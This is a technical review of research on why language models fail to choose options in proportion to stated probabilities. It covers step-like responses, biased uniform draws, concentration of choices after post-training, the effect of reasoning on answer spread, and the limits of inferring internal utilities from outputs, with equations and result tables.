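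The sampler supplies enough randomness for the task. When a model answers with one token at temperature 1, it only needs the right gap between two logits:

$$u_{\text{tea}} - u_{\text{coffee}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here p is the stated probability of tea. The gap should be −0.04 nats for p = 0.49, 2.2 for p = 0.9 and 4.6 for p = 0.99. These gaps produce the stated probabilities only at temperature 1. At temperature 0.6, a model with the correct gap for 90% would choose tea 97.5% of the time. An even split stays even at any temperature because equal logits always give equal probabilities.

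The test can't show whether a model has graded preferences. A model that can't mix its choices on request may still vary them when nobody mentions probabilities. In Foster's matching-pennies game, for example, Qwen3.8's immediate answers often varied across runs of the same prompt, although the instructions didn't ask for mixing. Conversely, a model that splits tea and coffee 40 to 60 on request may have no preference between them. The instruction is also unusual because either drink is an acceptable answer in any single run, so a failure can be seen only by tallying many runs.

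### A step at one half

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to output "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, with 100 separate calls for each value of p. All eight models gave almost no "1"s when p was below one half and almost only "1"s when it was above. At p = 0.45, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave "1" in 2 of 100 calls. Raising Gemini's temperature from 1 to its maximum of 2 made essentially no difference.

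The models worked out the correct probability but did not choose in proportion to it. In one prompt, a fragment of RNA matched two genes equally well, and the model had to assign it so that the final counts would reflect the genes' true activity. Earlier fragments had gone to gene A 1,000 times and to gene B 1,500 times, so the best policy was to choose A 40% of the time. All five models that Yang and Zhang tested reached this answer, yet they almost never chose A. Jang and colleagues found the same gap between describing survey answers and sampling them, and call it the KNOWS/DOES split.

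Which words were offered mattered only when their stated probabilities were equal. Yang and Zhang offered 11 pairs of words at 50% each, in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time, and also favoured "human" over "alien" and "1" over "0". But when the stated probability of the first-listed word fell to 49%, Gemini never chose it, even when the word was "sun". A model choosing in proportion to the stated probabilities would shift its log-odds by only 0.04 nats in response to that one-point change, whereas even a fall from 98% to 2% would be a shift of nearly 8 nats.

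With three options, the models' choices were still lopsided but no longer always favoured the most probable option. The prompt set the probability of "1" at 40%, gave "2" a probability q between 0 and 60%, and assigned the rest to "0". When q was between 20% and 40%, "1" was the most probable option and all five models chose it nearly every time. When q was zero, they nearly always chose "0", whose stated probability was 60%. But at q = 10%, where "0" had 50% and "1" had 40%, the share of "0" ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the model, so some models mostly or always chose options with lower stated probabilities. Yang and Zhang suspect a bias against "0" or against the last option listed.

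Asking for several outputs in one reply brought their average closer to the stated probabilities without making the choices random. Yang and Zhang measure step-likeness as four times the area between the response curve and the correct diagonal, so a perfect step scores 1 and perfect mixing scores 0. Gemini's averaged outputs scored 0.501 with two outputs per reply, 0.246 with three and 0.138 with ten. A model that only rounded to the nearest possible number of "1"s would score 0.5, 0.33 and 0.1, so most of the improvement could come from rounding.

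The counts support this explanation. If the ten draws in each reply were independent, with p = 0.15, 20% of replies would contain no "1", 35% would contain exactly one and 18% would contain three or more. Most models instead gave exactly one "1" in the great majority of 1,000 replies. Qwen 3 gave no "1" in 98.8% of its replies.

### Uniform draws

A step at one half might occur only because the model compares two numbers and treats the larger one as the right answer. A request for a uniform draw has no larger number to pick. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for one value per call from sets of digits, letters, colours or words, from a continuous interval, and from normal distributions. They tested models from the Gemini, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families, typically with 1,024 calls per task.

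They compared the answers with the target using goodness-of-fit tests, which give the probability that a perfect sampler would produce a mismatch at least as large. For digits from 0 to 9, a chi-square test gave a probability of about 10⁻²³⁵ for Qwen3-32B and less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ for Qwen3-8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. These models also failed Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the continuous targets, where the highest probability was about 10⁻⁴², for Gemini 3.0 Pro on a normal distribution.

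These values show that the shares are unequal, but not by how much. If the test used 1,024 answers, Qwen3-32B's sum of squared shares matches that of an even split among about five of the ten digits. The other three models were at least as concentrated as an even split among about four. This is a clear failure, but much less extreme than one digit taking every answer.

Reordering the options changed the model's favourites. It favoured "up" when the prompt listed "left, right, up, down, fire", and "left" and "right" when the prompt listed "up, down, left, right, fire". The third word was a favourite in both lists, so position appears to have mattered more than meaning. But some preferences, such as those for 7 and 42, seem to depend on the numbers themselves.

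Changing the sampler settings didn't fix the problem. Gu, De and colleagues varied temperature, top-p and top-k one at a time, but the p-values for uniform draws stayed close to zero. Above a temperature of 2, the answers also began to break the required format. Switching off reasoning didn't help either. Without it, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100. They also read OLMo 3 7B's first-token probabilities directly. The version trained to reason put 69% on the digit 3, while the version before that training gave each digit between 6% and 14%.

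The failure matters in practice when someone can exploit it. In one prompt, a security agent had to inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that even an attacker who knew how often it chose each server would escape inspection only 75% of the time. The attacker's best success rate against three Gemini models was between 96.6% and 99.9%. At the upper end, the agent inspected its least-inspected server about once in a thousand calls.

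### Nine targets and six models

Foster ran a more controlled version with the six newer models from his matching-pennies experiment. Each prompt offered two letters and stated the probability of choosing one, as in "Choose J with probability 1/3 and the other letter with probability 2/3". He tested nine target probabilities from 1/100 to 99/100, each in 12 variants of letters and order. The three open-weight models gave 480 answers per target at temperature 1 with no truncation, and the commercial models gave 120. Only the open-weight models also answered without reasoning.

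The table shows how often each model chose the named letter, in percent, for seven of the nine targets.

| Stated probability | 1% | 10% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 18 | 12 | 31 | 66 | 89 | 89 | 97 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, no reasoning | 56 | 65 | 71 | 81 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
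| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, reasoning | 0 | 2 | 4 | 90 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reasoning | 0 | 0 | 3 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All six models reproduce the step that Yang and Zhang found in older models when they reason first, but only Gemma does when answering immediately. Without reasoning, Qwen's rate of choosing the named letter rises fairly gradually with the target, although it is far off at 1% and 67%. Nemotron's immediate answers are mixed but barely respond to the instruction, since it chose the named letter 56% of the time when told to do so 1% of the time. Its choices at that target also depended on the order of the letters.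 It chose the named letter 38% of the time when that letter came first and 74% when it came second.

The average error across the nine targets, in percentage points, summarises the conditions:

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning with random-number tool | Expected from a perfect mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 9.1 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 18.2 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
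| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 29.8 | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | – | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

A model that always chose the more likely letter, and split its choices evenly when the target was 50%, would have an error of 15.4 points. This pattern accounts for most of the error in the reasoning column, and the differences between models come mainly from the 50% target. Flipping a fair coin would give an error of 29.0 points, so Nemotron's mixed immediate answers were no closer to the targets than coin flips. Varied answers alone are therefore weak evidence that a model's choices follow the stated probabilities.

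A higher temperature brought two of the three open-weight models closer to the targets. The error of Qwen's immediate answers was 17.6 points at a temperature of 0.25, 9.1 at 1, and 9.5 at 1.25. Nemotron's error fell from 36.7 to 29.8 points between 0.25 and 1, while Gemma's stayed near 18. Gemma never chose the less likely letter in 23,040 immediate answers to unequal targets, at temperatures up to 1.5.

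A model can describe a random draw in its reasoning without choosing randomly. Foster's keyword search found that 64.5% of Gemma's traces stated the result of an imagined draw, such as a number supposedly produced by a generator. At least about 2,300 of these traces were for unequal targets, even if all 480 answers to the 50% target are counted among them, and Gemma gave the more likely letter every time. Draws that followed the stated probabilities would have given the other letter about 17% of the time.

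Gemini's 51% at the even target also comes from pooling the two letter orders. It chose the named letter 35% of the time when that letter came first and 67% when it came second.

### Seeing earlier choices

In another condition, each model made ten decisions in a row for the same target, with or without a record of its earlier choices. At a 50% target, having the record brought the rates of five of the six models to between 49% and 55%. They achieved this largely by alternating, switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma's sequences and 46 of Qwen's contained exactly five of each letter. Independent draws would produce an even split in only about 12 of 48 sequences.

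When the target probabilities were unequal, the commercial models and Nemotron still chose the more likely letter nearly every time. Gemma and Qwen instead kept their counts close to the target within each sequence. When told to choose a letter with probability 1/3, Gemma chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences and Qwen did so in 41, compared with about 12 expected from independent draws. Both models almost never chose the less likely letter in the first decision of a sequence, when they had no earlier choices to balance.

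Gu, De and colleagues found a similar dependence in Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the prompt listed all its earlier draws, the model chose each digit about equally often, but it tended to move away from its latest choices. When the prompt gave only the last draw, the model jumped between low digits and 7. Showing a model its earlier choices can therefore correct how often it picks each option while making its next choice easier to predict.

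### Borrowed randomness

Foster's tool returned only a random number between 0 and 1. The model decided whether to request one and how to use it. The models used the tool in nearly every decision. When they did, they nearly always followed the obvious rule of choosing the named letter if the number was below its stated probability, and in most of the remaining cases they used an equivalent rule in reverse. When the target probabilities were unequal, Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron chose the less likely letter 663, 667 and 667 times in 3,840 decisions each, compared with an expected 666.

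A number written into the prompt works too. When Gu, De and colleagues supplied one, all the Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for uniform digits, but only those with at least 8 billion passed for normal distributions. The four larger models had the same p-value, 0.23, as one would expect if they had received the same numbers and converted them correctly.

A tool fails, however, if its output repeats from call to call. In the same study, Gemini models that could write and run code repeated their answers, probably because each call started the random-number generator from the same seed. Gemini 3.0 Pro's answers became reliable after an instruction to set the seed from the current time was added to the prompt.

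These successes show that the models understand the targets and can convert a random number into a choice. They don't show that the models assign graded probabilities to the letters, because once a model has its number, the rule allows only one correct answer. The variation across runs comes from the tool.

### Near-certain steps, mixed lists

A model can also produce a mix of options without a tool, even when each step is nearly certain. This happened when Gu, Pang and colleagues asked models to write lists of digits that followed two target distributions. One target gave the digit 2 a probability of 0.7 and the digits 1, 3 and 4 a probability of 0.1 each. The other was nearly flat, with 0.2 for the digit 4 and 0.1 for each of the other eight.

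They scored concentration by taking the largest probability at each step and averaging it over the list:

$$e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i P_t(i)$$

Here P_t(i) is the probability of digit i at step t, and T is the length of the list. A perfect sampler would score 0.7 on the first target and 0.2 on the second. The paper calls Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 D-models (for deterministic). They generally scored above 0.9 on both targets. The E-models (for exploratory) are Mistral Small, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Their scores were lower and varied more with the target, but still exceeded a perfect sampler's. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 0.897 on the first target.

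The next table gives the average distance from the target per digit, not the total variation distance. The last two columns give calculated benchmarks for a list that repeats one digit (2 for the first target) and for 100 independent draws from the target.

| Target and measure | D-models | E-models | One digit repeated | 100 perfect draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on one digit, each step | 0.179 | 0.101 | 0.15 | 0 |
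| 70% on one digit, whole list | 0.113 | 0.082 | 0.15 | 0.027 |
| Nearly flat, each step | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Nearly flat, whole list | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.20 | 0.025 |

On the flat target, the D-models' individual steps were far from the target, but their whole lists matched it as closely as perfect draws would. Their lists matched the other target much less closely. Qwen2.5's average distance from it was 0.159, slightly larger than that of a list containing only 2s. The claim that a list can follow the target despite near-certain steps therefore rests mainly on the flat target.

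A sample list from the distilled DeepSeek model shows how this is possible. Much of it repeats the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. Anyone who has seen the pattern can predict the next digit with near-certainty, so the probability at each step is close to 1. But every cycle contains two 4s and one of each other digit, which is exactly the target. The whole list reflects the average of the step distributions,

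$$\bar P(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}P_t(i)$$

and this average can be flat even when each distribution in it is steep, as long as the favoured digit keeps changing. Llama's sample reaches a similar result with a block of 1s, then a block of 2s, and so on.

It is less clear how the models keep to the totals. Gu, Pang and colleagues tested whether a digit's probability rises at the next step when the list contains too few of it. The correlation was very low, so they rejected this explanation and suggested that the models may plan the whole list. But their test would not detect the quota in Llama's list. While the model writes its block of 1s, the digit 2 falls further behind its target, yet its probability stays low until the block ends. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that the totals have no effect on the model's choices. Gemma and Qwen clearly filled quotas in Foster's experiment,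 where they reasoned about each decision.

The division into two types also looks less clear on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The average concentration of the first token on these questions was 0.895 for the three D-models tested and 0.887 for the four E-models. Llama, a D-model, scored 0.734, lower than every E-model. A high score on such questions may mean only that the model knows the answer.

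Steep probabilities at one step can therefore produce very different overall shares, depending on what varies before that step. Nothing varies before the first step, so if its probabilities are steep, nearly every run gives the same answer. In Yang and Zhang's experiment with two outputs per reply, the first output had a step-likeness of 0.958, although the average over both outputs was much closer to the target.

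When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning traces vary between runs, which could in principle spread its final answers across the options. This happened when the trace contained a random number. Without one, Gemma and Qwen each chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 of their reasoned answers where the target probabilities were unequal.

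## Why does one option often take nearly all the choices?

After pretraining, when a language model learns to predict a large body of text, developers usually train it to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly before releasing it. This post-training often concentrates the model's choices on fewer options. Reasoning before the answer can concentrate them further, but it can also hide real differences between the answers from separate runs.

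### Training for reward

In reward training, every answer y to a prompt gets a reward r(y), often from a second model fitted to people's ratings. Training raises the average reward but penalises departures from the original model. If p₀ is the original distribution over answers and p is the new one, training tries to maximise

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; b\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far p has moved from p₀, and b is the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires r(y) − b ln[p(y)/p₀(y)] to be the same for every answer, which gives

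$$p(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,\exp(r(y)/b)}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,\exp(r(y')/b)}$$

Suppose the original model chooses tea half the time and coffee half the time, and tea's reward is 0.2 higher. With b = 0.05, the odds of tea become exp(0.2/0.05) = exp(4), or about 55 to 1, so the probability of tea is about 0.98 and that of coffee about 0.02.

A gap of 0.2 can come from raters who are almost evenly split. Reward models usually use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap is the log-odds of the raters' choices, and ln(55/45) is 0.20. If 55% of raters prefer tea, a model trained with b = 1 would also choose tea 55% of the time, but one trained with b = 0.05 would choose it 98% of the time. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) warn in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a slight majority among raters can become a strong preference in this way.

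GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give a more extreme case. With b = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one of two equally likely answers more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. They conclude that even perfect optimisation of the training objective often concentrates probability on one answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under the penalty, every answer that had some probability before training keeps some, but a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is effectively zero.

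The formula is simpler in log-odds, because training just adds the reward gap divided by b:

$$\ln\frac{p(a)}{p(c)} = \ln\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(c)} + \frac{r(a)-r(c)}{b}$$

Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep their original odds, whatever the value of b. If the rewards differ, b determines whether the original favourite remains the more likely choice. Suppose the original model chooses tea over coffee by 4 to 1, but coffee's reward is 0.1 higher. With b = 0.1, the trained model still chooses tea 60% of the time. With b = 0.02, it chooses coffee 97% of the time.

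Some recent methods drop the penalty. According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the optimum is then degenerate. Only the answers with the highest reward keep any probability, and if several tie, the objective doesn't determine how they split it, so the split depends on the course of training. In the simplest case, with one logit per answer, gradient ascent changes each logit at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The more probable of two right answers therefore increases its lead. Suppose two right answers with equal rewards start at 40% and 20%, and a wrong one starts at 40%. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the right ones are at about 88% and 11%, so the odds between them have risen from 2:1 to 8:1.

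This calculation supports the claim in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that maximising the average reward alone is enough to cause concentration. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise found that diversity kept falling without the penalty. The penalty preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy.

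### A taste for typical text

Raters may also favour whatever the original model already finds likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer familiar, predictable text, and write the reward as true quality plus α ln p₀(y). Substituting this into the formula gives, for answers of equal quality,

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{b}$$

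Any positive α thus sharpens the original distribution. Zhang and colleagues tested for the effect using 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct. The more typical response in a pair tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness, and they estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model they used to measure typicality.

With α = 0.57 and b = 0.1, γ would be 6.7, and drinks with starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would end at about 0.87, 0.13, 0.01 and almost 0. These figures are only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, and the right value of b depends on the scale of the rewards. Like a lower temperature, this sharpening affects pairs and larger menus in the same way, so it doesn't change the sensitivity exponent.

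### The same choices before and after post-training

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked the base version of Llama 3.1 and four post-trained versions for a random integer from 0 to 10. The base model's answers were much closer to uniform. Its most common answer was already 7, and the post-trained versions chose 7 far more often, as one would expect if post-training had strengthened an existing bias.

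Their games directly measure how concentrated the model's choices are. In hide and seek, the model picked one of seven hiding places, and its opponent always searched the place the model was most likely to pick. The model's loss rate therefore equals the average probability of its most likely choice, apart from sampling error. The same holds for rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent always played the move that beats the model's most likely one. The table gives these loss rates in percent. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains it on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Tulu is an open recipe that applies SFT, DPO and reward training in turn.

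| Version of Llama 3.1 | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 14.3 | 14.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Base | 33.1 | 24.5 | 47.9 | 49.4 |
| Tulu after SFT | 59.1 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 47.7 |
| Tulu after DPO | 75.0 | 65.1 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 77.6 | 66.8 | 61.4 | 55.9 |
| Meta's own post-training | 56.5 | 69.0 | 57.8 | 67.1 |

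In hide and seek, SFT and DPO both made the choices much more concentrated, and the last stage of reward training added little. The effect was smaller in rock-paper-scissors, where the 70B model's choices were slightly less concentrated after SFT than in the base model. Each model received the prompt in its own format, which may explain some of the differences.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3 7B, an open model, through three courses of post-training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Their results can show where variety disappears, though they didn't test choices from a list of options. All figures are percentages of the base model's diversity.

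| Course of training | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reward training | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (reward training only) | – | – | – | 93 |

Most of the loss happened during SFT, which uses no reward, so the formula for reward training can't explain it. In SFT, a model minimises its error by matching the shares of answers in its training data. If the data contain tea in 60% of cases and coffee in 40%, it does best by giving them those probabilities, and if they contain only one answer to a prompt, it does best by giving that answer a probability of 1. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large loss in Think to its narrow data, which came from only two other models. Instruct's SFT started from the model that Think's SFT had produced, but used broader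 data, and it recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that SFT has no inherent bias towards concentration, and that models can be too diverse for their target.

RL-Zero's 93% does not rule out reward training as a cause of lost diversity, because this training achieved little on some tasks. A model that has barely changed will keep most of its diversity. On a set of school mathematics problems, RL-Zero models answered 49% to 61% correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

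Dierking and colleagues tested how quickly one-sided training changes choices between two options. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas in which one action expressed, for example, individualism and the other collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, the models favoured the trained side on nearly all new questions after training on a small fraction of the data. But the score records only which option had the higher probability, averaged over both orders of the options, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

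### Recovering variety

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that all good answers become equally likely. Their method picks a good answer z that the original model finds probable, then gives every answer y above a quality threshold the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + b\left[\ln p_0(z) - \ln p_0(y)\right]$$

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels p₀(y) and gives every good answer the same probability. The paper reports that the method improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules. Quality therefore does not require concentrating probability on one option. However, the target weights all answers above the threshold equally, so a model that reached it would show no graded preferences among them.

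Prompting can recover some variety without new training. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from the 70B Tulu model on a scale from 0 to 100%, and the base model scored 45%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 21% after SFT and 11% after DPO, but it stayed near 30% when they asked for several poems with probabilities. Poem quality was comparable on average, though it fell somewhat in smaller models. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that just asking for all the answers worked about as well or better, so the benefit may not come from stating the probabilities.

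### How reasoning hides the spread

When a model reasons first, an answer's share over many runs is its average probability at the end of a trace, weighted by how likely each trace is. Suppose 60% of traces argue for A and 40% for B, and each ends 99% sure of its letter. The probability of A is then

$$0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.598$$

Repeated runs split about 60 to 40 in favor of A, but at the end of any one trace, the model puts 99% probability on one option. In the 60% of traces that favor A, the letter probabilities look the same as they would for a model whose traces all argued for A. If we divide the variation as in Foster's game, only 4% comes from the choice of letter at the end of a trace, and 96% comes from differences between traces. Taking the most probable letter at the end of every trace would therefore leave the split at 60 to 40.

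Several studies have found that models become more certain of an answer as they reason. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that models gave their chosen letter a higher probability when they reasoned first, and that the increase was larger when the answer was wrong. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, traces that mentioned the predicted answer more often tended to end with more confidence in it, even when it was wrong. After writing reasoning that favors A, a model is more likely to write A next, so the probability of A partly measures its agreement with the preceding text.

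Reward training can also narrow the traces. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, training with b = 0.2 turns the 60–40 split into more than 99% for A. Traces that lead to A with the same reward keep their relative odds, so their wording can stay varied even when nearly all traces lead to A. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-trained models' final answers similarly used varied vocabulary to express nearly the same content. Raising the temperature may not produce more varied solutions. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that, on questions with many solutions, a higher temperature varied the wording but did not make models explore more solutions.

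### Reasoning on and off

Testing whether reasoning reduces the spread requires comparing final answers over many runs. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) measured the entropy of the answers to each question and found no consistent difference between reasoning and answering directly. Karouzos and colleagues switched off reasoning in the Think models by inserting an empty trace. Accuracy fell by 18% on school mathematics and 32% on geometry, but the diversity of answers increased on only a few tasks, and only slightly. They conclude that the loss of diversity comes from the trained weights rather than the act of reasoning.

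Other results show that the effect of reasoning depends on the model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 12 models repeatedly on factual questions and measured how many questions each answered correctly in at least a given share of runs. Reasoning made correct answers more consistent in six models trained to reason, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but less consistent in three Gemma 3 models that reasoned only because the prompt told them to. On Foster's stated probabilities, reasoning turned Qwen3.8's fairly gradual response into an abrupt switch.

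These findings are compatible because reasoning can make a model's choices either more or less consistent across runs. If the model compares 51% with 49% in every reasoning trace and picks the larger, all runs agree, however small the gap. If it weighs different considerations in different traces, its answers can vary more than they would without reasoning.

### Where the traces diverge

Every run starts from the same prompt, so differences in the final choice must arise at particular tokens. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) defines a forking token as one whose replacement would lead to a very different outcome. In *Forking Fast* (2026), Bigelow, Zur and colleagues located such points in the reasoning of two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. They generated one trace by greedy decoding. At each token (or each sentence, for the model trained to reason),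 they took every alternative next token with a probability of at least 5%, generated 200 continuations from each, and counted the final answers, weighted by the token's probability.

The answer shares stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches of the trace, then changed abruptly at a few forking points, sometimes after a single token. The shares at the start approximate what a user would see over many runs, except that the method ignores rare first tokens. Later shares apply only to runs that have followed the greedy trace up to that point.

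Finding a fork takes many continuations. Two independent sets of 200 continuations gave answer distributions that differed by a total variation distance of about 0.045 through chance alone. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so sets of 20 would differ by about 0.14, and noise in a small experiment could easily look like a fork. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses less compute by selecting possible forking points based on the model's confidence in its next tokens and resampling only from those. But confidence can also be low when two synonyms lead to the same answer, so low confidence alone doesn't identify a fork.

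Models often reach their final answer long before they finish reasoning. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens in five models came after a trial answer first matched the final one. These figures may exaggerate how early the models settle, since a trial answer can match by luck and then change again. Still, the probabilities of the final answer letter usually come too late to show what decided the choice.

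### When a confident choice is right

It can be reasonable for a model to choose the better option nearly every time, even if that option is only slightly better. Suppose the evidence available to a model supports a probability of 0.6 that A is correct and 0.4 that B is. If the model always answers A, it will be right 60% of the time. If it answers in proportion to the probabilities, it will be right only 52% of the time. Always choosing A is therefore reasonable, though reporting 99% confidence in A would be an error. Similarly, a model that slightly prefers tea to coffee loses nothing by always choosing tea, so its choices don't show how strong the preference is.

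Some of the diversity lost in training consists of errors that training was meant to remove. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they compared only correct answers. It was 38% on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions, so most of the loss on the second test was a reduction in the variety of acceptable answers.

Concentrating choices on one option does harm when the task needs variety, as in hide and seek, or when the model favours an option only because of its place in the list. It can also harm users whose needs differ from the majority's. Suggesting a recipe with meat by default is reasonable if the model switches when a user says they are vegan. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, however, models trained towards one side of a value became worse at choosing the other side when explicitly prompted to. Further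 training on recognising which answer matched which view restored much of this ability and left the default choices mostly unchanged.

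## What can outputs not show about the weights inside the model?

Even a perfect record of a model's choices is compatible with many different sets of values inside the model. Reading the logits rules out some of them, but others remain until someone examines the network's internal state. (The weights in question are still option weights, not the network's parameters, which often go by the same name.)

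### Differences, not levels

Suppose one model has logits of 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0 for tea, coffee, juice and water, and another has 101.39, 101.10, 100.69 and 100. The softmax gives both models the same probabilities. If logits measured value, the second model would value every drink far more, but no choice among the drinks could show this. Adding "no drink" as an option would only show the difference in value between each drink and having none.

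Buchanan and Foster include this in their model of the logits:

$$u_i(x) = \kappa V_i(x) + \zeta(x)$$

Here V is an option's utility, κ is the scale and ζ(x) is an amount that all the token logits share for prompt x. Because ζ can differ between prompts, tea's logit in one question can't be compared with coffee's logit in another, even when both are visible.

Utilities fitted to choices have the same limit. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted separate utilities for one model under several personas. They note that multiplying all of a persona's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the fit unchanged, so they standardised each set before comparing them. The results can show that one persona ranks mathematics higher relative to other tasks than another persona does, but not that it likes mathematics more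 in absolute terms.

### A strong preference or a low temperature

A model that picks tea over coffee 88% of the time has log-odds of 2 for that pair. If the sampler's temperature is 1, the logits differ by 2. At a temperature of 0.5 they differ by only 1, and at a temperature of 2 they differ by 4. Choices depend on the scale and the temperature only through their ratio:

$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \frac{\kappa}{T}\,(V_a - V_b)$$

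If the provider doesn't disclose the temperature, a mild preference can look like a strong one. At temperature 1, the model with a gap of 1 would choose tea 73% of the time and the model with a gap of 4 would choose it 98% of the time.

Reading the logits removes the uncertainty about temperature but not about κ, the scale that converts utility differences into logit gaps. A gap of 2 could be a utility difference of 2 with κ = 1, or a difference of 1 with κ = 2. Buchanan and Foster measure utility in points of expected return and assume that κ is the same in every prompt. Without some way to fix the scale, it is unclear what it means for one model to have stronger preferences than another. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign that these models have preferences over more of the outcomes, but a model with the same relative values and a larger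 κ would also be more decisive.

Ratios of differences do survive. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the gap between tea and coffee is 21% of the gap between tea and water. At a temperature of 0.5 the weights look like 16, 9, 4 and 1, and the figure is still 21%. The exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues calculate survive for a similar reason. They fit a curve to the utility of N units of a good X,

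$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

and find the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. Rescaling all the utilities doesn't change where they are equal. Objections to these rates therefore have to concern something else, such as how the model understood the question.

### Different mechanisms, same shares

If tea beats coffee 95% of the time and coffee beats juice 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that tea beats juice at odds of 361 to 1. Thurstone's model with equal normal noise implies odds of about 2,000 to 1. In 500 choices between tea and juice, juice would win about 1.4 times on average under Bradley-Terry and 0.25 times under Thurstone, so counting answers would rarely show which model fits better. Token probabilities could show this because they measure extreme odds directly.

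It is harder to tell one noisy ranking from a mixture of rankings. Chawla and colleagues list three explanations from choice theory for why a consistent chooser might make inconsistent choices: comparison on several dimensions, correlated noise, and aggregation of different rankings, which is the one they pursue. Offering three options at once can help, because the mixture described earlier never picks tea from all three options, while other choosers with the same results on pairs often do.

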